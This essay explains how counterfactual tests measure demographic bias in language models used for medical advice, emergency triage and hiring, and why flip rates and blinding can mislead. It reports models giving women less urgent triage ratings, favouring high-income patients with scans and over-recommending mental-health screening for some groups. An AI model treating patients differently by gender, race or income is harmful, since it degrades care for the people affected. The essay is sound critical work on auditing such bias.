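Mutual information can make a stable model look unstable. Suppose a model recommends a test for all 100 patients, both before and after an edit. Its answers never change, but the mutual information is zero, because an answer that is always "yes" can't help predict anything. A model that recommends a test for only 50 of the patients, and also never changes its answers, gets the maximum of one bit. The models in the study almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended a test or other resource, while the students recommended self-management much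 more often. The models' one-sided answers could therefore explain part of the difference in mutual information.

For each edit, the paper reports how often the models' majority answer matched the students'. Only one of the 12 comparisons between an original and a gender edit was significant. Swapping the gender of cancer patients reduced agreement on whether they needed a visit from 82% to 66% of 50 cases. Removing gender made no significant difference to any question. But agreement can fall because either the models or the students changed their answers.

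*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, replaced the students with ten physicians, who averaged 12 years' experience. It scored every answer against the majority view of three physicians on the original case. The table shows accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit.

| | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
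| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.1% | 69.8% | 65.9% |

Some models lost far more accuracy than the physicians, but most of them lost about the same amount whether the edit swapped gender or removed it. GPT-4o rewrote the text for both edits, so the loss could come from the rewriting instead of the gender.

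To check whether the edits had changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over the gender and style edits, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek 14.2. A change in medical content is therefore a less likely explanation, but without a neutral rewording for comparison, the losses can't be attributed to gender specifically.

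MedGemma was less accurate about visits when the original patient was a woman, and it remained less accurate on those cases after the swap, when the text described a man. This gap seems to come from the cases rather than the stated gender.

Earlier work by the same group also suggests that wording alone can matter. According to MIT News, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) found that typos and extra white space could distort a model's treatment recommendations, as could missing gender markers.

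### Several changes in one edit

One of the MedPerturb patients is a 58-year-old woman with colorectal cancer whose husband caught her when she almost passed out. In the swapped version, "female" becomes "male", "she" becomes "he" and the husband becomes a wife. In the version without gender, the husband becomes a partner, "she" becomes "they" (as in "they have had mild diarrhea"), and the heading "Gender:" has nothing after it. The blank field, or the word "they" if it suggests that the patient is nonbinary, might affect a model's answer in a way that a lack of information about gender would not.

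Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe every such edit as a compound treatment, a term from research on cause and effect. The edit changes both the attribute and the wording, and a tester could have worded it in several ways. "The effect of gender" is a single quantity only if all those wordings have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance.

Suppose a model recommends a visit for 60% of patients when the text describes each as "28F". The figure stays at 60% if the tester writes "28M" instead, falls to 55% if the tester writes "a 28-year-old man", and rises to 63% if the tester changes only the pronouns. The measured effect of gender is then 0, −5 or +3 percentage points, depending on the wording.

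Some tests accidentally change much more than the attribute they are meant to vary. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 9,450 prompts that vary the race, gender and age of the person described. The researchers grouped prompts that shared a gender and age, deleted the race term and corrected "a" and "an". The prompts within each group would then have been identical if only race had varied, but they still differed in 1,729 of the 1,890 groups.

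### A rewording of the same size

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to compare each gender edit with a baseline paraphrase that changes the same amount of text. For each case, they measure the share of the original's tokens that the gender edit changed. Another model, GPT-5.2, then rewords the original until it has changed the same share, leaving the gender alone. The tested model answers all three versions.

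In a Reddit question about arms that ache after sneezing, swapping "28F" for "28M" changes one of the 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

If *D*(gender) is the distance between the model's responses to the original and the gender edit, and *D*(rewording) the distance between its responses to the original and the paraphrase, the test asks whether

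average of [*D*(gender) − *D*(rewording)] > 0.

The distance can be 1 if the answer flips and 0 if it doesn't. It can also be the change in the model's probability of answering "yes", which captures shifts too small to flip the answer.

Larger rewordings flip more answers. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 change between 5% and 60% of the tokens in the MedPerturb cases without changing gender. As the share grew, the flip rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 6% to 14% on self-management and from 5% to 13% on visits.

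This is why a tester can't compare removals and swaps by their raw flip rates. A swap often replaces one word with another, while a removal may delete words, turn "she has" into "they have" and rearrange the rest of the sentence. In MedPerturb, two of the removals changed more than a fifth of the tokens, and none of the swaps did. The table uses invented figures to show how this could mislead a tester.

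| Edit | Tokens changed | Flips after the edit | Flips after a rewording of that size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 2% | 7% | 4% | 3 points |
| Removal | 12% | 9% | 9% | 0 |

The removal has the higher flip rate, but only the swap changes more answers than a rewording would.

The method detects strong effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases and a 70-billion-parameter model in 96%, far more often than after rewording. Making the patient a year older should not change the answer to that question, and it had almost no detectable effect.

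### Gender edits against the baseline

Yang and colleagues first tried the comparison on 919 medical exam questions from MedQA, after excluding those where gender was relevant. An 8-billion-parameter model changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a rewording of the same size, a difference of about seven questions. Without the rewording figure, someone might report that one answer in seven depended on the patient's gender.

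A 70-billion-parameter model flipped less often overall, but the difference between swapping gender and rewording was larger. It flipped on 7.4% of questions after a swap and 6.0% after rewording. This difference was statistically significant, so gender may have had an effect of its own in this model, on roughly 13 of the 919 questions.

They then repeated part of MedPerturb with the two Llama models and all 100 of the cancer and Reddit cases. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five were for colourful language in the smaller model, so no test of a gender edit was significant.

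The models changed their answers about as often after either gender edit as after rewording. Compared with rewording, swapping gender changed at most one more answer per 100, and removing it changed the same number or up to two fewer.

Using repeated runs of the same prompt as the baseline would have led to a different conclusion here, though it might have saved effort. Swapping gender changed the larger model's answers by more than random variation on two of the three questions, while removing gender never did for either model. Of the 14 combinations of edit, question and model that exceeded random variation, 12 were not significant against the paraphrases. The two tests also use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not account for all of the difference in results.

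The re-analysis doesn't overturn everything in the original study. It doesn't cover GPT-4 or the fourth model, and no medical students read the paraphrases. Models may well be more easily swayed than people by how a patient writes, but the gender edits provide little evidence that models respond to gender in particular.

### Equal distances in different directions

Yang and colleagues also tested DiscrimEval, a set of high-stakes yes-or-no decisions that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had used in 2023 to report discrimination by the company's Claude 2.0 model. In 70 scenarios, they changed the gender, race or age of a white 60-year-old man in 14 ways. With the larger Llama model, making the person Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%.

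None of the 14 changes affected either Llama model's answers significantly more than a rewording of the same size did. Yang and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the original finding, which was about a different model.

It also doesn't rule out discrimination by the Llama models, because these tests measure how far an answer moves but not in which direction. Suppose a rewording raises the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while changing the person's race raises them by 1 in every scenario. The average distance is the same, so the test shows no difference between the two changes, even though the model consistently favours one race.

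The effects of rewording don't always cancel out on average. Yang and colleagues repeated an older test of whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would deny patients pain treatment. The average probability of denial differed at the 5% significance level in 13 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, while matched rewordings shifted the average in all 28. An average shift after a change of race therefore also needs a rewording baseline, but that baseline should keep the signs of the changes, so that increases and decreases can offset each other.

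Yang and colleagues did use signs in a test on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Two Qwen models had to say which profession each person had. With *y* for the log-odds of "professor" after an edit and *z* for the log-odds on the original biography, the researchers fitted

*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*z* + *βd* + error,

where *d* is +1 if the edit made the person a woman, −1 if it made them a man, and 0 if it left gender alone. The estimate of *β* was about −0.5 for both models, and it was overwhelmingly significant. Describing the person as a woman made "professor" less likely.

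This shift hardly affected the flip rate. Swapping gender changed the larger Qwen model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. The model was usually so confident that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed its answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the other model's flip rate no longer differed significantly from the baseline, although the directional effect was as clear as before.

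### When a test finds nothing

The biographies show that a small sample can hide a real effect, and MedPerturb offers only 100 cases. A rough calculation gives an idea of what it could miss. Suppose a gender edit and a rewording each flip six cases, with no overlap. The difference between them is then +1 in six cases, −1 in six and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation *s* of about 0.35. The smallest difference that a study of *n* cases has an 80% chance of detecting is about

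2.8 × *s* / √*n* = 2.8 × 0.35 / 10 ≈ 0.10.

The gender edit would have to flip about ten more cases per 100 than rewording for the test to detect a difference, and correcting for multiple tests raises that number. Measures based on probabilities are more sensitive, but they can't be used on models whose developers don't release the probabilities.

A paraphrase can also change the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache may sound slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one, so a model that becomes more cautious could be responding appropriately to that difference. If many paraphrases do this, the baseline is too high and the test will miss some effects of gender. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend interpreting their null results as a failure to distinguish the effects of gender from those of rewording.

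Flip rates are especially poor at revealing small biases in models that give variable answers. Suppose a model recommends a visit with probability *p* for one version of a case and *q* for the other. If the answers are independent, they differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the same version also differ sometimes, with an average probability of *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

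(*p* − *q*)².

Suppose a model recommends a visit for 50% of men and 40% of otherwise identical women. Its recommendation then changes in 50% of pairs when gender is swapped and in 49% when the prompt is unchanged, so a ten-point gap adds only one point to the flip rate. Bellibatlu and M. (2026) make this argument about medical agents in *Instability Floors*, where one agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of runs on the same prompt. They conclude that a flip rate no higher than that of unchanged prompts isn't evidence of fairness, and that testers should use a signed, paired comparison.

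A tester can show that an effect is negligible with an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within a chosen tolerance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used such tests on 17 models, comparing patients of various races and both sexes with a white man in the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main part of the study was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the full set.

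For pain ratings, every difference was small enough to rule out a gap of one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and in a smaller experiment with four models, the data couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. A hospital could reasonably conclude that these models rate pain much the same for the groups tested, but not that they would prescribe opioids equally.

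## Emergency triage: when a hidden attribute makes a model look fair

Nurses in most US emergency departments rate arriving patients on the Emergency Severity Index. Level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, and level 5 is for those unlikely to need even a blood test. A patient with a less urgent rating usually waits longer.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether language models rate a patient differently when the patient's gender changes. They also tried hiding the patient's gender from the models.

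The researchers wrote 9,368 short patient descriptions from the records of a Boston hospital. The age, gender, main complaint, vital signs and medications were real, and they added a first name typical of the patient's gender and race. For 9,346 descriptions, they wrote a second copy with the other gender, for a total of 18,714. "Keisha, 59-year-old female", who had abdominal pain and rapid breathing, became "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" with the same symptoms. The other 22 patients had complaints specific to one sex, such as prostate trouble.

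Young and Matthews report the flip rate and a ratio. The ratio divides the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating by the number in which the man did. With *F* for the flip rate and *r* for the ratio, the signed gap is

*F* × (*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1).

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio | Signed gap (positive means women rated less urgent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5 points |
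| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

Nemotron changed its rating almost four times as often as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had the larger gap between women and men. DeepSeek's preference was strongest for chest pain, where the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the ratios are compatible with no preference for either sex.

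The ratio can be misleading on its own because it can improve while the signed gap grows. When Young and Matthews asked the models to reason step by step, DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, but its flip rate rose to 57.5%, so the signed gap nearly doubled, to 8.6 points.

Another prompt told the models not to let demographics influence their judgment. Gemini's ratio fell to 1.10, and DeepSeek's barely changed. GPT-4.1-Nano, which had been close to even, gave men the less urgent rating more often, with a gap of 4.2 points, about as large as DeepSeek's original gap against women.

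### Comparing a description with itself

For the blind condition, Young and Matthews deleted the line with the patient's name, age and gender and changed any remaining pronouns to "they". Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%.

The two copies of each description differed only in name and gender, so deleting both details made the copies identical. Keisha and DeShawn both became an unnamed patient with abdominal pain, a heart rate of 78 and a pain score of 8. The flip rate in the blind condition therefore measures how often a model gives two different ratings to the same description.

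Young and Matthews also measured this directly for Gemini by running 500 descriptions twice. Two of the 499 pairs with usable answers differed (0.4%). The agreement between 0.4% and 0.5% confirms that the deletion worked, since a leftover name or pronoun could have made the copies differ. It can't show that Gemini treats women and men equally, because neither copy identifies the patient as a woman or a man.

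It also can't show that the ratings are right. Even with the full descriptions, Gemini put only 1.6% of patients in level 1, while the hospital's nurses had put 16.8% there. A model that underrates the sickest patients will usually do so in both blinded copies, so the pair will count as consistent.

The table compares flip rates with and without blinding. It also shows how closely each model agrees with the nurses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Larger disagreements lower the score more.

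| Model | Flip rate, full | Flip rate, blinded | Agreement, full | Agreement, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.458 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 0.535 | 0.446 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.456 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.436 | 0.208 |

Young and Matthews conclude that blinding left DeepSeek's flip rate unchanged and raised Mistral's and Nemotron's. But when the copies are identical, a flip can't be a response to gender. These models must be giving unstable answers, even at the least random setting. The direction of the flips fits this explanation, because random flips should favour each side equally often, and all five ratios in the blind condition are statistically compatible with 1.

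This also weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance. All five models exceeded 5%, so they conclude that all five are sensitive to gender. But DeepSeek and Mistral exceed 5% even on identical text, so their flip rates aren't evidence of sensitivity to gender. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 is still evidence of it, because random flips wouldn't go against women twice as often as against men.

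The proper baseline is the flip rate when the full descriptions are run twice, which Young and Matthews measured only for Gemini. Subtracting the blinded flip rate from the full one wouldn't fix the problem, because a model may be less stable when it has less information. Nemotron flipped more often on identical blinded copies than on copies with different genders.

### Keisha, Aaliyah and DeShawn

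A tester who wants to change Keisha's gender can change the word "female", the name, or both. Young and Matthews tried several of these edits with Gemini and DeepSeek and compared each edited description with the original.

| Edit | Gemini flips | Gemini ratio | DeepSeek flips | DeepSeek ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name both changed | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender changed, name kept | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
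| Name changed to another of the same gender | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

Changing only the gender word produced a difference against women in DeepSeek, but in Gemini the difference appeared only when the name changed as well. Young and Matthews conclude that the two models show a similar bias through opposite mechanisms, so a remedy that works for one may not work for the other.

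The DeepSeek half of this is fairly convincing, but it is weaker evidence about names than it seems. The name-only edit changed Keisha to Aaliyah, another Black woman's name, so it shows only that DeepSeek doesn't consistently favour one woman's name over another. It doesn't show what effect a man's name would have, because the description "DeShawn, 59-year-old female" is missing from the test.

DeepSeek's signed gap was 4.4 points when both the name and the gender word changed, and 2.4 points when only the gender word did. If most flips were by a single level, changing the gender of the name accounts for roughly the other 2.0 points. Names may therefore affect DeepSeek's output almost as much as the word "female" does.

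The Gemini results are less reliable. Young and Matthews ran the main Gemini tests through one hosting service and the three additional edits through another. They collected one rating for each edited description and apparently compared it with the original description's rating from the first service. If so, the comparison would count any difference between the services as an effect of the edit.

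That would explain why all three additional edits produced flip rates of 18% to 19%, even the change from Keisha to Aaliyah, while changing both name and gender produced only 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender make the model's ratings more consistent. A simpler explanation is that the two services often rate the same text differently. The repeat-run figure of 0.4% can't rule this out because both runs used the second service.

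### Keeping the age

Age is important in triage, so a hospital that hides patient attributes from a model would probably want to keep age. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 when name and gender were removed but age was kept, and 1.00 when age was removed too. Young and Matthews infer that age, alone or combined with the symptoms, accounts for the remaining bias.

This doesn't follow, because the two figures come from different comparisons. The 1.25 comes from comparing the original description with a copy that left out name and gender. The age was the same in both. The 1.00 comes from comparing two blinded copies with each other. Those copies were identical, so the ratio would have been close to 1 whatever information they kept, even the age.

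A removal test should find a ratio above 1 if the original ratings are biased and the blinding works perfectly. If DeepSeek rates a patient of unstated gender halfway between a woman and a man, removing "female" makes women's ratings more urgent by half the swap gap, about 2.2 points, and removing "male" makes men's less urgent by the same amount. Under that assumption, with 12.9% of ratings changing, the original descriptions would show a ratio of about 7.55 / 5.35 = 1.41 against women. The observed ratio of 1.25 isn't far off. It is unclear, though, how Young and Matthews calculated a ratio between women and men when one of the two descriptions has no gender.

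Other results in the study are better evidence that age matters. In the ordinary swap test, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.87 for patients under 45, 2.90 for those aged 45 to 64 and 1.97 for older patients. Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 in the youngest group to 2.13 in the oldest. So the effect of gender varies with the patient's age, or with something related to age, such as the symptoms. A tester could tell these two explanations apart by swapping gender in the same descriptions with and without the age, and comparing the two swap gaps.

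### When sex and age are medical facts

In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) gave a model a set of triage criteria that lists a possible ectopic pregnancy as level 2. An ectopic pregnancy develops outside the womb and can be fatal. A nurse has to consider it when a woman of 25 has abdominal pain, but not when the patient is a man or a woman of 80. If all three patients are described as "abdominal pain, age and sex withheld", the model can't make that distinction.

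Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related visits but kept visits for ordinary abdominal pain. Some of the pairs in which a younger woman got the more urgent rating may therefore reflect sound medical judgment. That can't explain DeepSeek's results, because it gave women with abdominal pain the less urgent rating 2.4 times as often as men.

Blinding reduced agreement with the nurses for every model, by 0.014 for Gemini, about 0.04 for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, 0.09 for DeepSeek and 0.23 for Nemotron. The researchers had set 0.05 as the largest acceptable reduction. Since the blind condition removed age as well as gender, the figures don't show how much hiding gender alone would reduce agreement. The nurses' ratings may also be biased, in which case some of the reduction does not make triage worse for patients.

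A formula can harm women because it ignores sex. In the United States and many other countries, doctors have ranked patients waiting for a liver transplant by their MELD score, which estimates how soon a patient will die without one. The older versions didn't use sex, so changing "female" to "male" on a patient's record would not have changed the score. They did use creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. Women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* explains that women therefore received fewer points for creatinine, waited longer and were more likely than men to die on the list.

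*Revising the MELD Score to Address Sex-Bias in Liver Transplant Prioritization* estimates the size of the problem in 1,759 patients, 650 of them women. Converting the women's creatinine to the equivalent values for men raised their scores by a median of 2.2 points and would have moved 72 women from below 20 to 20 or more. A newer version, MELD 3.0, includes sex and gives women about 1.3 extra points. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* notes that MELD 3.0 corrected the classification of 15% of women and 4% of men. But *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, a study of the period since the US adopted MELD 3.0 in 2023, found that women on the waiting list still fared worse than men.

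Creatinine shows why hiding sex doesn't guarantee equal treatment of women and men with different records. A triage model could make a similar mistake with a symptom or vital sign that means something different in women. The blinded pairs can't detect this, because both copies list the same symptoms and vital signs.

Tests that remove or swap a protected attribute can't detect proxies either. If a woman's file lists an oral contraceptive, the drug stays in the file when her sex is removed or changed to male. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could guess patients' race from clinical summaries better than chance, although few of the summaries mentioned race. The likely clues were other illnesses, medications and patterns of care.

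In Zhang's experiment, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater severity. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely than equally ill Black patients to arrive by ambulance, so the model could favour white patients without being told anyone's race. Young and Matthews cite this work as evidence that blinding can fail. The experiment shows that the model responds to proxies, but it doesn't test blinding, because Zhang's descriptions stated each patient's gender, race and age.

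To find out how women and men with different records fare, a tester has to compare the urgency levels a model gives real patients with the care they turned out to need. Young and Matthews linked their descriptions to hospital admissions. Among patients whom a model gave the same urgency level, the shares of women and men later admitted differed by at most 2.6 percentage points. However, the analysis seems to include both copies of each description. Every patient would then count once as a woman and once as a man, with the same admission record, which would largely guarantee similar shares. Using only the original descriptions would avoid this.

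### Adding a patient with no stated identity

Blinding is more useful as a test when the tester compares the blinded description with labelled ones. Omar and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental-health assessment. They compared the labelled cases with a control that stated no identity.

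Models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. The control gives the model only the medical facts, so comparing each group with it shows which group's recommended care changed.

Removing the attribute can also reveal a change shared by several groups, which a swap between them would miss. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 recommended a mental-health assessment in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels.

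*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same method in 2026 to OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot that draws on published research and that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. OpenEvidence recommended mental-health screening in 9% of cases with no stated identity (the control), 47% of those labelled as Black transgender women, and 78% to 87% of those labelled as unhoused. It therefore recommended screening for Black transgender women about five times as often as for the control, but a tester who compared them only with unhoused patients might conclude that the chatbot neglects their mental health. Some extra screening of unhoused patients could be justified, but comparing them with the control can't show how much. OpenEvidence was consistent across the labels on urgency, tests and treatment.

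Comparisons with an unlabelled patient can separate the effect of mentioning an attribute at all from a difference between groups. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) had models rate 352 real cases from a children's emergency department, then added one line of background to each. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

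| Added line | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | +17 points |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% | +9 points |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | +18 points |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% | −13 points |

Both insurance lines made the ratings less urgent, so much of the change came from mentioning insurance at all. The housing lines pushed the ratings in opposite directions. Random variation can't explain either result, because this model gave the same answers in five repeated runs. But the added lines made the descriptions longer, and Aljohani and colleagues didn't include an irrelevant line, such as the colour of the child's coat, as a paraphrase baseline.

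Aljohani and colleagues checked whether a model with stable ratings still responded to medically important details. A version of Qwen with extra training on triage cases changed its rating after only about 5% of the background lines. When they added that the child was having a seizure, it gave a more urgent rating in every case. They also separated insurance and housing from details such as a recent hospital stay, which could be a good reason to see a child sooner.

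A patient description with no label isn't necessarily a neutral baseline, because a model may assume a default group. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* tested an earlier version of ChatGPT on sentences from invented clinical notes, asking whether they mentioned social circumstances such as employment or transport. On one of two tasks, ChatGPT's answers changed significantly more often when researchers added that the patient was female than when they added that the patient was male. This would be expected if the model had assumed that unlabelled patients were male.

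## Hiring: changed names and anonymous applications

Researchers test employers for discrimination by changing the name on a job application, and some governments have tried to prevent discrimination by hiding the name. The tests usually show that employers prefer applicants from the majority group. But when some French firms received CVs without names, minority applicants did worse than when the firms could see the names. Both results can be correct because the studies changed different things and involved different employers.

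### Emily, Lakisha and 1,300 job adverts

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented CVs in response to newspaper adverts for sales, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Half had names typical of white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and half had names typical of Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. They chose the first names from birth records and asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records, because many people didn't recognise them as Black names.

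Most employers received four CVs, two stronger and two weaker, and one of each pair, chosen at random, had a Black name. Employers called back 9.65% of the CVs with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a swap gap of 3.2 percentage points. An applicant with a white name had to send about 10 applications to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15.

The four CVs differed in content and layout, so one employer's choice between them does not show that race was the reason. Over the whole experiment, these differences should favour each group about equally, because the names were assigned at random. Employers favoured the white names in 111 of 1,323 adverts and the Black names in 46. As in the housing tests, some of the 46 may be due to chance and some to a real preference for Black applicants.

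Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found a smaller gap in a much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 companies, and distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women did about equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

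Neither experiment included applications without names, so the results can't show how employers would have responded to them. They also can't show whether Lakisha's name reduced her callbacks or Emily's name increased hers.

### Hiding the name

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a trial of anonymous CVs run with the French public employment service. The service invited firms with more than 50 employees, and 62% accepted. For each vacancy, an employment agent picked suitable applicants, and a random draw decided whether the firm saw their full CVs or anonymous ones. The anonymous CVs left out the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, the three economists' research network. Applicants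 counted as minority candidates if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

The firms' interview rate was 2.4 percentage points lower for minority candidates than for others with full CVs, and 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

The blinded patient descriptions in the triage study were identical, but anonymous CVs still differ in education and experience, so hiding identities doesn't have to close the gap between groups. To isolate the effect of showing identities, let *R* be the interview rate with full CVs minus the rate with anonymous CVs. Then

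*R*(minority) − *R*(majority) = −2.4 − (−13.0) = +10.6 points,

or 10.7 before rounding. Showing identities therefore helped minority candidates more than it helped the others. If someone had sent these firms the same CV under two names, the minority name would probably have done better. This is only an approximation to a name swap, because the two groups had different CVs and the anonymous versions also hid age, sex and family.

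Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007) got a more encouraging result in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, a study of Gothenburg, Sweden, where parts of the city administration used anonymous applications. They compared changes in recruitment in those parts with changes elsewhere in the administration, adjusting for applicants' qualifications. Anonymity increased the chances of an interview for both women and people of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but immigrants did not.

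IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* points out that anonymity may only postpone discrimination until the interview, when interviewers can see and hear the applicant. The Swedish result for immigrants is consistent with this, but Eurofound, an EU agency, cautions that the data are too uncertain to establish a backlash at the interview stage.

In a trial by the Australian government's behavioural economics team, hiding candidates' identities reduced the number of women and minority candidates on shortlists (*Going Blind to See More Clearly*, 2017). More than 2,000 public servants drew up a shortlist for an imaginary senior job, some from ordinary applications and some from anonymous ones. Those who could see who the candidates were were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women, and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men, than those who could not. The participants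 knew it was an exercise, so they may have been more generous to women and minorities than they would be when filling a real vacancy.

### Firms that volunteer

The employers in Boston and Chicago couldn't opt out of the experiment because they didn't know about it, whereas the French firms could decline to take part in theirs. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that, among firms that saw full CVs, those that had volunteered were about twice as likely to interview minority candidates as those that had declined.

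A firm can favour minority candidates only if it can identify them. Suppose an anonymity trial had included only the 46 employers that favoured the Black names in the Boston and Chicago experiment. If their preference was real, hiding the names would have reduced callbacks for Black applicants, even though Black names were a disadvantage across the whole experiment.

Self-selection can therefore reconcile the French trial with the name-swap studies, but it doesn't follow that compulsory anonymity would help. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) provides some evidence from Helsinki, where the city required anonymous applications for 13 job titles in a 2020 pilot. Managers chose whom to interview from summaries that left out the applicant's name, address, age, language skills and school. The researchers compared changes in hiring for these jobs with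 changes for the city's other jobs.

Compulsory anonymity helped applicants with foreign-sounding names get hired, and appears to have closed the gap between them and applicants with Finnish names. It had no detectable effect on women's chances of being hired, or on how much new employees earned or how long they stayed.

The Helsinki result supports the self-selection explanation, but it rests on very few people. The anonymous vacancies led to 62 hires. About 7% of the city's applicants had foreign-sounding first names, and 7% of 62 is about four people. The city had also planned to choose the anonymous vacancies at random but dropped the plan, partly because there were too few of them. Helsinki and the French firms also differ in more than whether participation was compulsory, since Helsinki is a public employer in another country.

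After the pilot, managers could choose whether to use anonymous applications. Their personal characteristics then predicted who used them, which wasn't the case during the pilot. Kanninen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the managers who opted in were more or less favourable to foreign-named applicants. Results from a voluntary scheme could therefore understate or overstate the benefit of a compulsory one.

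### Gaps in a work history

The other explanation for the French result is that firms couldn't make allowances for minority candidates' weak points when CVs were anonymous. Minority candidates in the trial more often had gaps in their work history. When firms could see who the candidates were, they gave these gaps less weight for minority candidates, possibly because they knew that these candidates have a harder time finding work.

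An invented example shows how this could widen the gap. In each group, an employer interviews 20% of applicants who have no career break. A break reduces the chance of an interview by 15 percentage points for a majority applicant but only 5 for a minority applicant. Breaks appear in 60% of minority CVs and 20% of majority CVs.

| | Minority interview rate | Majority interview rate |
|---|---|---|
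| Identity shown | 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 17% | 20 − 0.2 × 15 = 17% |
| Identity hidden, every break costs 15 points | 20 − 0.6 × 15 = 11% | 20 − 0.2 × 15 = 17% |

Hiding identities creates a 6-point gap, although this employer doesn't prefer minority applicants in general. A swap test would show no difference on CVs without breaks and a 10-point advantage for the minority name on CVs with breaks.

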